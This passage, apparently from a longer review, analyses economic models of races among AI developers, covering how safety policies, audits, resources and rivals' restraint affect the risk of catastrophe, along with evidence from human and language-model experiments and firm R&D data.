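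Faster safety progress has two opposing effects on this ratio. It can make racing less dangerous, because racing firms move away from the threshold more slowly. It also reduces the extra growth that racing brings, and this effect is always the larger one if the hazard never rises at an increasing rate. Patience matters only because racing firms face greater hazards later, so it has no effect if the hazard above the threshold is constant.

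These results have the same sign for every hazard curve in the class, but they don't show whether firms speed up or slow down. For example, suppose that $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$ still, and that the hazard is 0.8 everywhere above the threshold.

| Speed of safety progress | Cutoffs | Equilibria | Firms' speed, starting tied at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 and 1.80 | Racing | 1 |
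| 0.50 | 0.50 and 1.00 | Racing and pacing | 1 or 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 and 0.90 | Racing and pacing | 1 or 0.55 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 and 0.60 | Pacing | 0.70 |

When safety progress rises from 0.10 to 0.50, pacing becomes possible, but firms that are already racing have no reason to stop on their own. When it rises from 0.50 to 0.55, racing firms don't change their speed and pacing firms speed up. A further rise to 0.70 rules out racing.

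A higher hazard or a lower discount rate doesn't change the speed of pacing firms, so either change can lower the fastest and slowest speeds in the last column but can't raise them. Neither change determines which equilibrium the firms choose. If safety is far enough behind, firms following the pacing strategy race forever instead of staying at the threshold.

Faster safety progress may not rule out racing. If the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold and the slope is small enough, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

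### Hidden progress

So far, each firm has been able to see its rival's capability immediately. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that develop models internally and deploy them after a fixed lag $L$. A new model affects profits and risk only once the firm deploys it, and rivals can't see it until then. A firm that races secretly for the length of the lag therefore gains a lead of $(1-g)L$ before its rival can respond.

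A longer lag never makes pacing easier to sustain, and it matters only at intermediate effective hazards. Firms can't sustain pacing at any lag if the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, and they can sustain it at every lag if the effective hazard is above the upper cutoff. In between, there is a longest lag at which firms can sustain pacing, provided the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff. The next table applies the paper's formula to a constant hazard, with $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$, $r=3$ and $g=0.5$.

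| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag at which firms can sustain pacing |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | No limit |

With these numbers, a lag of 0.35 is about the time a firm at full speed would take to double its profits if its rival stood still. So moderate risks can support pacing only if each firm finds out fairly quickly when the other departs from it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could shorten the lag. This gives a firm a reason to welcome evaluators even if they don't make its own models safer.

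This conclusion seems to conflict with the earlier models in which publishing capabilities could make a race more dangerous. In those models, developers choose their level of safety only once, so they can learn that a race is close but can't punish a rival for speeding up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms can respond to what they learn. The effect of transparency therefore depends partly on whether developers have time to respond before the race ends.

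### Choosing when to deploy

Developers can also learn from one another's mistakes. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study two firms that each choose whether to deploy an AI system in the first or second of two periods. Deploying an unsafe system could cause a catastrophe, and the firm pays for only part of the harm. Deployment reveals whether the system is safe, and a firm can withdraw an unsafe one before the second period. A firm that waits can run a beta test, which gives an imperfect signal of safety.

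A firm that deploys first gets a larger share of the market, for example because it collects user data and customers find it hard to switch. This encourages early deployment. But the two firms' systems are likely to share flaws, so a firm that waits can learn from its rival's experience, which encourages delay.

A simpler example shows how these incentives can change a firm's response to a rival. Suppose that both systems are safe or both are unsafe, with equal probability. If they are safe, the market is worth 8, and firms that deploy at the same time split it equally. Deploying an unsafe system costs a firm 3.

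| Market value to early firm, late firm | Testing before deployment | Gain from deploying early if rival waits | Gain if rival deploys early | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | Perfect | 0.5 | 0.5 | Both deploy early |
| 5, 3 | None | 0.5 | −1 | One deploys early |
| 5, 3 | Perfect | −1 | −1 | Both wait |

In the first row, each firm's expected payoff is 0.5, but it would be 2 if both waited for the test. In the second row, early deployment is a strategic substitute. If the firm that was going to deploy early commits to waiting, its rival has nobody to learn from and deploys early itself.

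In their fuller model, Choi and colleagues find that how competition distorts the timing of deployment depends on how likely a system is to be unsafe. At low risk, competition can make firms deploy earlier than would maximise their joint profit. At higher risk, too few firms deploy early, because each would rather wait and learn from the other. At still higher risk, both wait whether they compete or coordinate. Premature deployment is more likely when the first-mover advantage is greater. It is also more likely when the systems are more similar, even though similarity lets firms learn more from each other. More accurate beta testing can make premature deployment more or less likely.

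Deployment dates can also be complements. If a firm learns more from a beta test than it would from its rival's experience, the rival's early deployment makes the firm more eager to deploy early too. There may be one equilibrium in which both deploy early and another in which they don't. Choi and colleagues attribute the early one to fear of missing out. By committing to wait, a firm could then persuade its rival to wait as well.

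Liability can correct only some of these incentives. For a single firm, private and social incentives align if the ratio of uncompensated harm to the firm's liability equals the ratio of consumers' benefits to its profit. With two firms, the same rule aligns their joint interests with society's, but each may still deploy too early to get ahead of the other. Choi and colleagues therefore suggest reducing first-mover advantages and making systems less alike, or regulating deployment directly when governments can't do either.

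## From developers' speeds to the risk of catastrophe

A policy can slow some developers while speeding up others, and it can also change how dangerous any given speed is. To find its effect on risk, let $H(x_1,\dots,x_N,t)$ be the cumulative hazard, where $t$ is the strength of the policy. The probability of catastrophe, $1-e^{-H}$, always moves in the same direction as $H$. For a small change in the policy,

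$$\frac{dH}{dt}=\frac{\partial H}{\partial t}+\sum_i\frac{\partial H}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{dx_i}{dt}.$$

The term before the sum is the policy's direct effect, the change in hazard if every developer kept its old speed. Each term in the sum is the change in a developer's speed times that developer's marginal danger, which is the hazard that an extra unit of its speed adds. If all the terms have the same sign, we know whether risk rises or falls without knowing any magnitudes. If they don't, we need a limit on how large the opposing terms can be.

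### When safer developers slow down and others speed up

In the earlier example of three developers sharing a market, developer 1 cut its speed from 3 to 1 and the other two sped up from 3 to 3.67. Those developers ignored danger, so we can attach any hazard to their speeds without changing what they do. Suppose each unit of speed adds a fixed hazard, and a unit of the rivals' speed is $k$ times as dangerous as a unit of developer 1's. The hazard changes in proportion to $-2+1.33k$, so risk rises if $k$ is above 1.5. A careful developer that slows down alone could therefore make a catastrophe more likely.

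In general, if rivals offset a fraction $\phi$ of the cut, risk rises when $k$ is above $1/\phi$. The next table applies this to identical rivals that each slow by 0.5 when the others' total speed rises by 1.

| Number of rivals | Share of the cut they offset | Risk rises if $k$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 |
| 2 | 67% | 1.5 |
| 4 | 80% | 1.25 |
| 9 | 90% | 1.11 |

With nine rivals, restraint backfires if their speed is just over 11 percent more dangerous per unit than that of the developer that slows down. If we know only that total speed falls, we can conclude that risk falls too as long as the rivals' speed is no more dangerous per unit than that developer's. With complements, the rivals also slow down, so risk falls whatever the value of $k$, provided that speed adds danger.

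Policies that favour one developer raise the same issue, because they speed up some developers relative to others, and developers differ in how careful they are. Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its competitors often reduces safety.

Even when developers are equally dangerous, the result can depend on how the hazard combines their speeds.

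| Hazard proportional to | Before the cut | After the cut | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total speed | 9 | 8.33 | −7% |
| Sum of speeds to the power 1.5 | 15.6 | 15.0 | −4% |
| Sum of squared speeds | 27 | 27.9 | +3% |
| Fastest developer's speed | 3 | 3.67 | +22% |

Total speed falls in every row. But if each extra unit of a developer's speed adds more danger than the last, two developers at 3.67 and one at 1 can be more dangerous than three at 3. If the risk depends only on the fastest developer, it rises whenever a rival speeds up. The hazard in Fudenberg and Koh's model is of this last kind because it depends on how far the more capable firm is above the safety threshold.

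### When slower development is more dangerous

Marginal danger can also be negative. Gan distinguishes state hazard from step hazard. State hazard comes from running models at the capability level a company has already reached, so it builds up month by month. Step hazard comes from training more capable models with unknown properties, so it builds up with each advance. A slower developer reaches each level with more safety knowledge, but it is exposed to the state hazard at that level for longer.

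In Gan's baseline, where racing companies take 18 months to get through the period of rapid development, a month's delay lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.108 through extra knowledge and raises it by 0.026 through longer exposure. If racing companies took nine months, the reduction would be 0.110 and the increase 0.064, so delay would lower the hazard by much less overall. If companies learned nothing about safety in the meantime, delay would only lengthen exposure. Slowing every developer would then raise the risk, and the conclusion about complements would reverse.

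### How much of a safety gain racing takes back

A rule that makes developers do more safety work lowers the hazard at any given speed. But when safety and speed are complements, the rule also gives developers a reason to go faster. If they speed up enough, the rule raises the hazard overall.

Gan measures both effects by imposing a higher safety share on all three companies and letting them choose their research shares again. The calculation holds fixed the contest's sensitivity to a lead, the prize, the discount rate and the underlying danger of each level of capability. Customers receive whatever compute remains. The third column of the table follows from the equations in Gan's paper but does not appear there.

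| Safety share | Research share in the race | Risk if research stayed at 50% | Risk in the race | Risk under the best common rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 59% | 65% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 46% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Raising the safety share from 5 to 25 percent would reduce the probability of catastrophe by about 29 percentage points if the companies kept their old research shares. But they raise their research shares from 50 to 75 percent, which adds back about 8 points. They stop at 75 percent only because they have no compute left, so with a looser limit they might offset more of the reduction.

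Gan also varies how much knowledge safety research produces.

| Safety productivity | Research share in the race | Risk if research stayed at 50% | Risk in the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 times baseline | 95% | 85.7% | 89.1% |
| Baseline | 50% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 1.25 times baseline | 61% | 63.0% | 66.1% |
| 1.5 times baseline | 78% | 51.1% | 59.1% |
| 2 times baseline | 95% | 31.6% | 44.0% |

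Above the baseline, the companies lose between 26 and 34 percent of the safety gain by racing faster. Below it, their response has the opposite sign, because when safety research produces little, they learn little from a month of delay and race at the maximum of 95 percent. Raising productivity from 0.75 to 1 then slows them down, which reinforces the direct effect. Risk therefore falls steadily down the table, although the research share falls and then rises.

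The offset can be complete in other models. The earlier race under the ratio rule had a hazard proportional to $X^k$, where $X$ is total speed and $k$ is now a power. Its equilibrium hazard was $(N-1)/k$, whatever the constant of proportionality. If better safety techniques halve the hazard at every speed, then with three developers and $k=2$, each developer goes 41 percent faster and the probability of catastrophe stays at 63 percent. In the earlier example where the government subsidised a single developer's safety spending, the developer's response more than offset the direct effect, so risk rose from 18 to 26 percent. Whether a safety policy raises or lowers risk therefore depends on the model, even among models in which safety work always makes a given speed less dangerous.

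### The White House accord

Gan applies these results to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. Each company agreed to put internal controls on its models, set up a team to check that the controls work, appoint an external auditor and form an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and does not limit developers' speeds.

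Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race in the model, because each company can still choose its research share and gains as much as before from getting ahead. Audits could still lower risk by making companies do more safety work or by making that work more productive, but the companies would then race faster, as in the two tables. Turning the accord into law would make the audits binding but still let each company choose its speed. Gan contrasts the accord with a common limit on research shares and the immediate publication of all capability findings, both of which slow the race in the model.

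This conclusion assumes that each company chooses one research share for the whole race, so no company can respond to what an auditor learns about another. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, firms can sustain pacing more easily if they quickly find out when a rival speeds up. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results, so it may not provide that information. Gan's model also doesn't measure how well audits work.

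### More resources for each developer

The policies so far act directly on speed or safety. A government can also change how much computing power or money developers have to divide between the two. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed humans at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays arrival.

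The three economists find that splitting a fixed pool of industry resources among more firms shifts those resources towards speed, which raises both total speed and conditional doom risk, the probability of doom given that somebody achieves AGI. Above a critical market size, the firms' expected payoff from achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, but they race anyway. Giving each firm more resources always brings the expected arrival of AGI forward, but its effect on conditional doom risk changes sign at the critical size. According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the economists work, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because each can then do more safety work alongside its capability work.

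A simpler race, which is not their model, shows how the sign can change. Each of $N$ firms has resources $K$ and puts a share $a_i$ into speed and the rest into safety. It achieves AGI at the rate $Ka_i$, and if it does, the probability of doom is $a_i$. The winner gets 1 if there is no doom, and doom costs every firm 1. With discount rate $r$, firm $i$'s expected payoff is

$$U_i=\frac{a_i(1-a_i)-\sum_j a_j^2}{r/K+\sum_j a_j}.$$

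Setting the derivative with respect to $a_i$ to zero gives

$$a_i=\frac{1-U_i}{4}.$$

A firm puts less into speed when the race is worth more to it, because achieving AGI ends the race. More resources shorten the race, so discounting reduces its eventual gains and losses by less. If the race has positive value, that value rises and firms shift towards safety, but if the value is negative, it falls further and they shift towards speed. The next table uses a discount rate of 0.1 a year.

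| Firms | Resources per firm | Conditional doom risk | Expected wait for AGI | Each firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 23.9% | 21 years | 0.05 |
| 2 | 1 | 21.4% | 2.3 years | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 25.0% | 13 years | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 25.0% | 1.3 years | 0 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 26.7% | 7.5 years | −0.07 |
| 5 | 1 | 28.2% | 0.7 years | −0.13 |

The critical number of firms here is three. If each firm's loss from doom were $D$ times the prize, the critical number would be $2+1/D$, so the worse doom is for the firms, the fewer firms it takes for extra resources to raise the risk. With five firms and resources of 1, a firm that put nothing into speed would lower its payoff from −0.13 to −0.26, because the other four could still cause doom. In the Harris School's account, Dziuda gives the same reason for racing despite a negative payoff. A firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it takes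 part, so it may as well try to win.

More resources always bring AGI sooner, because resources affect the share $a$ only through how soon the race is likely to end. Suppose tenfold resources left the expected arrival date unchanged. Firms would then choose the same share as before, but the same share of ten times the resources would bring AGI sooner, a contradiction. The date must therefore keep moving in one direction as resources grow, and that direction is earlier because the date is very distant when resources are tiny. Conditional doom risk depends only on the share, so the effect of resources on it has the same sign as the firms' response. If doom depended on the total amount of safety work instead, resources would also affect it directly, and the sign of the overall effect might change at a different number of firms or not at all.

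Doom can become more likely in the near term even when conditional risk falls. With two firms, the tenfold increase in resources lowers conditional risk from 24 to 21 percent but raises the probability of doom within ten years from 9 to 21 percent, because AGI is much more likely to arrive in that time.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* also bears on unilateral restraint. The Harris School reports that if one firm credibly commits to more safety and less speed, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave every firm better off. A cautious public project could have a similar effect on private competitors. If the competitors do slow down, all the terms in the sum have the same sign and risk falls.

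However, firms may not slow down even if they would suffer a larger loss from doom. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the loss from catastrophe appears in every player's payoff but cancels out of the condition that determines when each one deploys its system, so its size doesn't deter anyone. This requires each player to expect the same loss whether it deploys first or lets its rival do so. The loss doesn't cancel in the simpler race above, where a firm can make doom less likely by putting more into safety.

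### More developers

The effect of adding a developer depends on whether it brings new resources. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues hold the industry's resources fixed, whereas in Gan's race each new company arrives with its own compute. Gan first scales the hazard so that the industry's total hazard at a given research share doesn't depend on the number of companies. Under this scaling, companies race harder as others join, and the probability of catastrophe rises from 53 percent with two companies to 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four.

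If instead the danger from each company's development doesn't depend on how many companies there are, companies may slow down as others join. With Gan's numbers, the incentive to race for the prize is strongest with three companies and weaker with four or five. Total risk still rises with each added company, up to five, because the newcomer brings a hazard of its own. The industry can therefore become more dangerous even as each developer slows down. These are numerical results for one set of parameters, and Gan doesn't claim they hold generally.

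### Risk and welfare

A policy that lowers the risk of catastrophe may still leave people worse off. In Gan's race with a 25 percent safety share, for example, the companies use all their compute for research and safety, leaving none for customers. The model doesn't include that loss. Gan's common rule likewise maximises the companies' joint payoff, which excludes benefits to consumers and the harm a catastrophe would do to people outside the companies.

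Slower development also delays the benefits of AI. The best common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 6 percent but extends the period of rapid development from 18 to 69 months. Suppose a catastrophe only deprives people of the benefits of AI, and those benefits begin when that period ends. A person would then prefer the race only if they discounted future benefits by more than about 31 percent a year. Gan also considers a less dangerous case, in which the race carries a 25 percent risk and the best common rule a 4 percent risk. Under that rule, the period would end at about 48 months by Gan's formula for arrival dates, and a person would prefer the race if their discount rate were above about 10 percent. Counting deaths and other losses from a catastrophe would raise both of these threshold discount rates.

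Firms' interests don't settle the question either. Bueno de Mesquita points out that firms may support industry-wide rules because common limits reduce the pressure on them to sacrifice safety. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect incumbent firms and their profits. The same rule can do both. Consolidation, for instance, could lower the risk of doom while letting the remaining firms charge more. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues therefore claim only that consolidation, limits on resources, commitment devices and cautious public entry can improve welfare in some environments.

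## Evidence on how developers respond to one another

Whether one developer's restraint slows its rivals or speeds them up often depends on facts we can't get from theory, such as how much a developer has to lose or how quickly danger grows. We could instead try to observe the response directly, using an event that changes one developer's speed and affects its rivals only through that change. A fire at a data centre that only one company uses might qualify, but a fall in chip prices would not, because it speeds up every company.

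For example, suppose each of two developers has a best response of $3-0.5y$ to a rival's speed $y$, so their speeds are substitutes.

| Event | Developer 1's speed | Developer 2's speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| Cheaper chips raise both best responses by 0.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| A fire lowers developer 1's best response by 0.3 | 1.6 | 2.2 |

When the fire slows developer 1 by 0.4, developer 2 speeds up by 0.2, so the slope of developer 2's response is −0.5. When chips get cheaper, both developers speed up, and an observer might wrongly conclude that they are matching each other.

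AI developers buy similar chips, read the same research and face the same politicians, so the fact that they speed up or slow down together is weak evidence that their speeds are complements. A voluntary slowdown is also hard to interpret. If a developer slows down because it has found something dangerous, rivals that hear about the danger may slow down too, even if they would have sped up had a data-centre fire slowed it down instead. Someone predicting how rivals would respond to a similar announcement would want to include the effect of the news about the danger, but someone predicting their response to a legal limit on one company would not.

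### An experiment with people

An experiment can rule out many common influences. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), 340 people recruited online completed a race against a randomly matched opponent. The table gives a participant's payoff in each round.

| | Opponent chooses Safe | Opponent chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Participant chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
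| Participant chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds and from then on had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. Whoever had advanced further won 100 units, worth £2. The winner then risked losing everything, with a probability proportional to the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe. The maximum probability was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the treatment. The loser kept the payoffs from each round and faced no such risk.

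The researchers preregistered the prediction that people would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. But from the second round on, participants chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time in both treatments. In the 10 percent treatment, which the researchers added later, the figure was 64 percent. Participants' willingness to gamble, measured before the race, didn't predict their choices.

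The results on how participants responded to one another come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers turned to after these null results. After an opponent chose Unsafe, the odds that a participant would choose Unsafe in the next round were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the regression. A participant who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then choose it 65 to 70 percent of the time. Another regression, planned in advance to test for risk preferences, allowed for some pairs choosing Unsafe more often than others throughout. In that regression, the odds were only 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

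Random matching doesn't fully solve the identification problem, because an opponent's latest choice may be a reply to the participant's own earlier choices. Someone who tends to choose Unsafe may provoke Unsafe choices from an opponent and then appear to be copying them. A cleaner test would examine whether participants' second-round choices vary with their opponents' first-round choices, which the participants could not have influenced. The published regressions pool all rounds from the second onwards, and the researchers warn against interpreting the associations as causal.

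The evidence that falling behind makes people less safe is weaker. When both participants had just chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by 21 percent in one regression and 26 percent in another, but only the second result was statistically significant. When a participant had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, a longer lead was associated with slightly more Unsafe choices. Simpler regressions that didn't separate these cases also found a small positive association between lead and Unsafe choices, but it was not significant at the usual level.

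Even if participants did match their opponents, they may not have been choosing a best response. Choosing Unsafe raises a participant's payoff in a round by 1.4 whatever the opponent does, so the round payoffs give no reason to match. Participants may have been rewarding Safe choices and punishing Unsafe ones, as people often do in repeated games. However, matching can also be in a participant's interest over the whole race. At a maximum risk of 90 percent, someone who starts Safe and then copies an Unsafe opponent stays half a step behind, collects the higher round payoffs and never faces the winner's risk. The experiment doesn't separate these motives, and companies with billions at stake may not reciprocate as people do over a £2 prize.

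The experiment also leaves out shared risk, since an Unsafe choice endangers only the person who makes it. Participants couldn't commit in advance to choosing Safe, so we can't observe how people respond to a commitment.

### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues reported in *Humans Are More Diverse* on language models playing the same game against copies of themselves. They trained a statistical model to predict each player's next choice from five facts about the race, and measured how much its predictions relied on each fact. The table covers people and six of the seven language models they compared.

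| Player | Unsafe choices in first five rounds | Weight on opponent's last choice | Weight on size of lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% | 33% |
| People | 56% | 48% | 14% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | 15% | 23% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% | 13% |

GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did, but the opponent's last choice was far less useful for predicting the model's next choice than a person's. So two groups can be equally cautious on average and still respond differently to a rival. The predictive weights don't show whether a rival's Unsafe choice made an Unsafe response more or less likely.

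A common influence can look like a response to a rival. Claude Opus 5, playing against a copy of itself, almost always chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. Both copies saw the same risk level, so each one's last choice predicted the other's next choice even if neither was responding to the other.

The effect of race position is also hard to interpret. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when last. When the prompt gave it a risk-seeking persona, it chose Unsafe 63 percent of the time when leading and 50 percent when last. Pham and colleagues think this reversal reflects selection more than any effect of being ahead, because players that choose Unsafe more often tend to take the lead.

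Language models may not understand the game well enough to choose a best response. Pham and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, which was not one of the seven models. It correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules, but only 22 percent of those that required updating the state of the race and 17 percent of those about expected payoffs. Pham and colleagues describe all their findings as exploratory.

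### Research spending by ordinary companies

Data on ordinary companies come from real decisions with much larger stakes. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, used data on American firms to separate two effects of one firm's research and development (R&D) on another. A firm can learn from research in technologies close to its own, and it can lose customers to firms that improve competing products. They measured how close firms' technologies were by comparing their patents, and how directly firms competed by comparing their sales across industries.

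Bloom and colleagues made no assumption about whether research by product rivals is a strategic complement or a strategic substitute. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen repeated the analysis with more firms and data up to 2015 in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* (2019). The next table shows the change in a firm's R&D spending, as a share of its sales, when its product rivals' accumulated R&D is 10 percent higher. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

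| Estimate | Firms in sample | Change in R&D share | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, data to 2001 | 705 | +0.8% | 0.2% to 1.4% |
| Repeated, data to 2015 | 1,985 | +0.5% | 0.2% to 0.8% |
| Repeated, allowing rivalry across related industries | 1,985 | +0.9% | 0.5% to 1.3% |
| Repeated, using tax credits | 1,985 | +0.5% | About 0 to 1.0% |

All four estimates are positive, which suggests that R&D by product rivals is a weak strategic complement. Lucking and colleagues write that the second estimate implies a 5.4 percent rise, but both variables are in logarithms, so their coefficient of 0.054 implies about 0.5 percent.

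The last row comes closest to the ideal test. American states and the federal government have changed their R&D tax credits at different times, and firms have laboratories in different states. A new credit can therefore make research cheaper for a firm's rival without changing demand for the firm's own products. It might still affect the firm in other ways, such as by raising engineers' wages in a state where both do research. The estimate is also less certain than the others and is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level.

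There are two further reasons to doubt the sign. These estimates measure R&D as a share of sales, which would rise if a firm lost customers to rivals and kept its R&D budget the same. Lucking and colleagues also find that firms produce fewer citation-weighted patents when their product rivals do more R&D. They suggest that rivals' research lowers the marginal benefit of a firm's own, as it would if R&D were a strategic substitute.

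If we nevertheless apply the second estimate to three equal AI developers, the response is small. If one developer had half as much accumulated research, each of the other two would face rivals with a quarter less research in total, and would reduce its own R&D share by about 1.5 percent. Gan's model predicts a much larger response to a near-halt.

AI developers also use similar technologies, which could add to the response. In the second estimate's regression, a firm's R&D share is about 1.2 percent higher when accumulated R&D in similar technologies is 10 percent higher. But these figures are averages over firms that mostly work in manufacturing and don't share a risk of catastrophe. Leaders and laggards could also respond in opposite directions, which an average wouldn't show.

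### What AI developers did in 2026

AI developers' own behaviour in 2026 is more relevant, but it doesn't show how they respond to a rival's speed. After Anthropic decided to let outside evaluators work inside the company, OpenAI promised in September to do the same. This is fairly good evidence that OpenAI was responding to Anthropic, because it promised to do what Anthropic had just done. Public pressure on both companies may still have contributed, and a promise to let evaluators in is weaker evidence than actually doing so.

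However, OpenAI's promise concerned a safety measure, and outside evaluators don't limit how fast a company trains its models. A developer might match its rival's safety measures while speeding up, especially if safety work makes speed less dangerous. The evaluators might also help developers slow down together later, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest. We can't infer from OpenAI's promise which of these would happen. The White House accord of the same month is even weaker evidence of how developers respond to one another, because six companies signed it together.

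Anthropic's revised Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing the risks of its models, dropped an earlier pledge to pause. The pledge applied only in certain circumstances, so dropping it may not have changed any developer's speed at the time. Anthropic also chose when to drop it, so if rivals then weakened their own commitments, they might have been responding either to Anthropic or to commercial pressures that it faced too. If Anthropic dropped the pledge because it expected rivals to keep going during a pause, that would be evidence of what it believed about them rather than of how they would act.

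Training pauses are closer to the change we want to study, since they affect speed directly. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in 2026, and Anthropic's delay lasted at least six weeks. But Anthropic delayed over safety concerns that its rivals may have shared. A rival that also slowed down might have been responding to those concerns rather than to the delay, and one that didn't might have been too committed to its plans to change them within six weeks.

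A rival's public behaviour during a pause is also a poor measure of its speed. A rival that releases a model during the pause probably began training it months earlier, and one that releases nothing may have sped up its training. To measure the response, we would need to know how much computing power each rival was using for training before, during and after the pause, and how much it had planned to use. Even then, rivals might respond differently to a longer delay than to a six-week one, since in Gan's model a small cut and a near-halt can have opposite effects.
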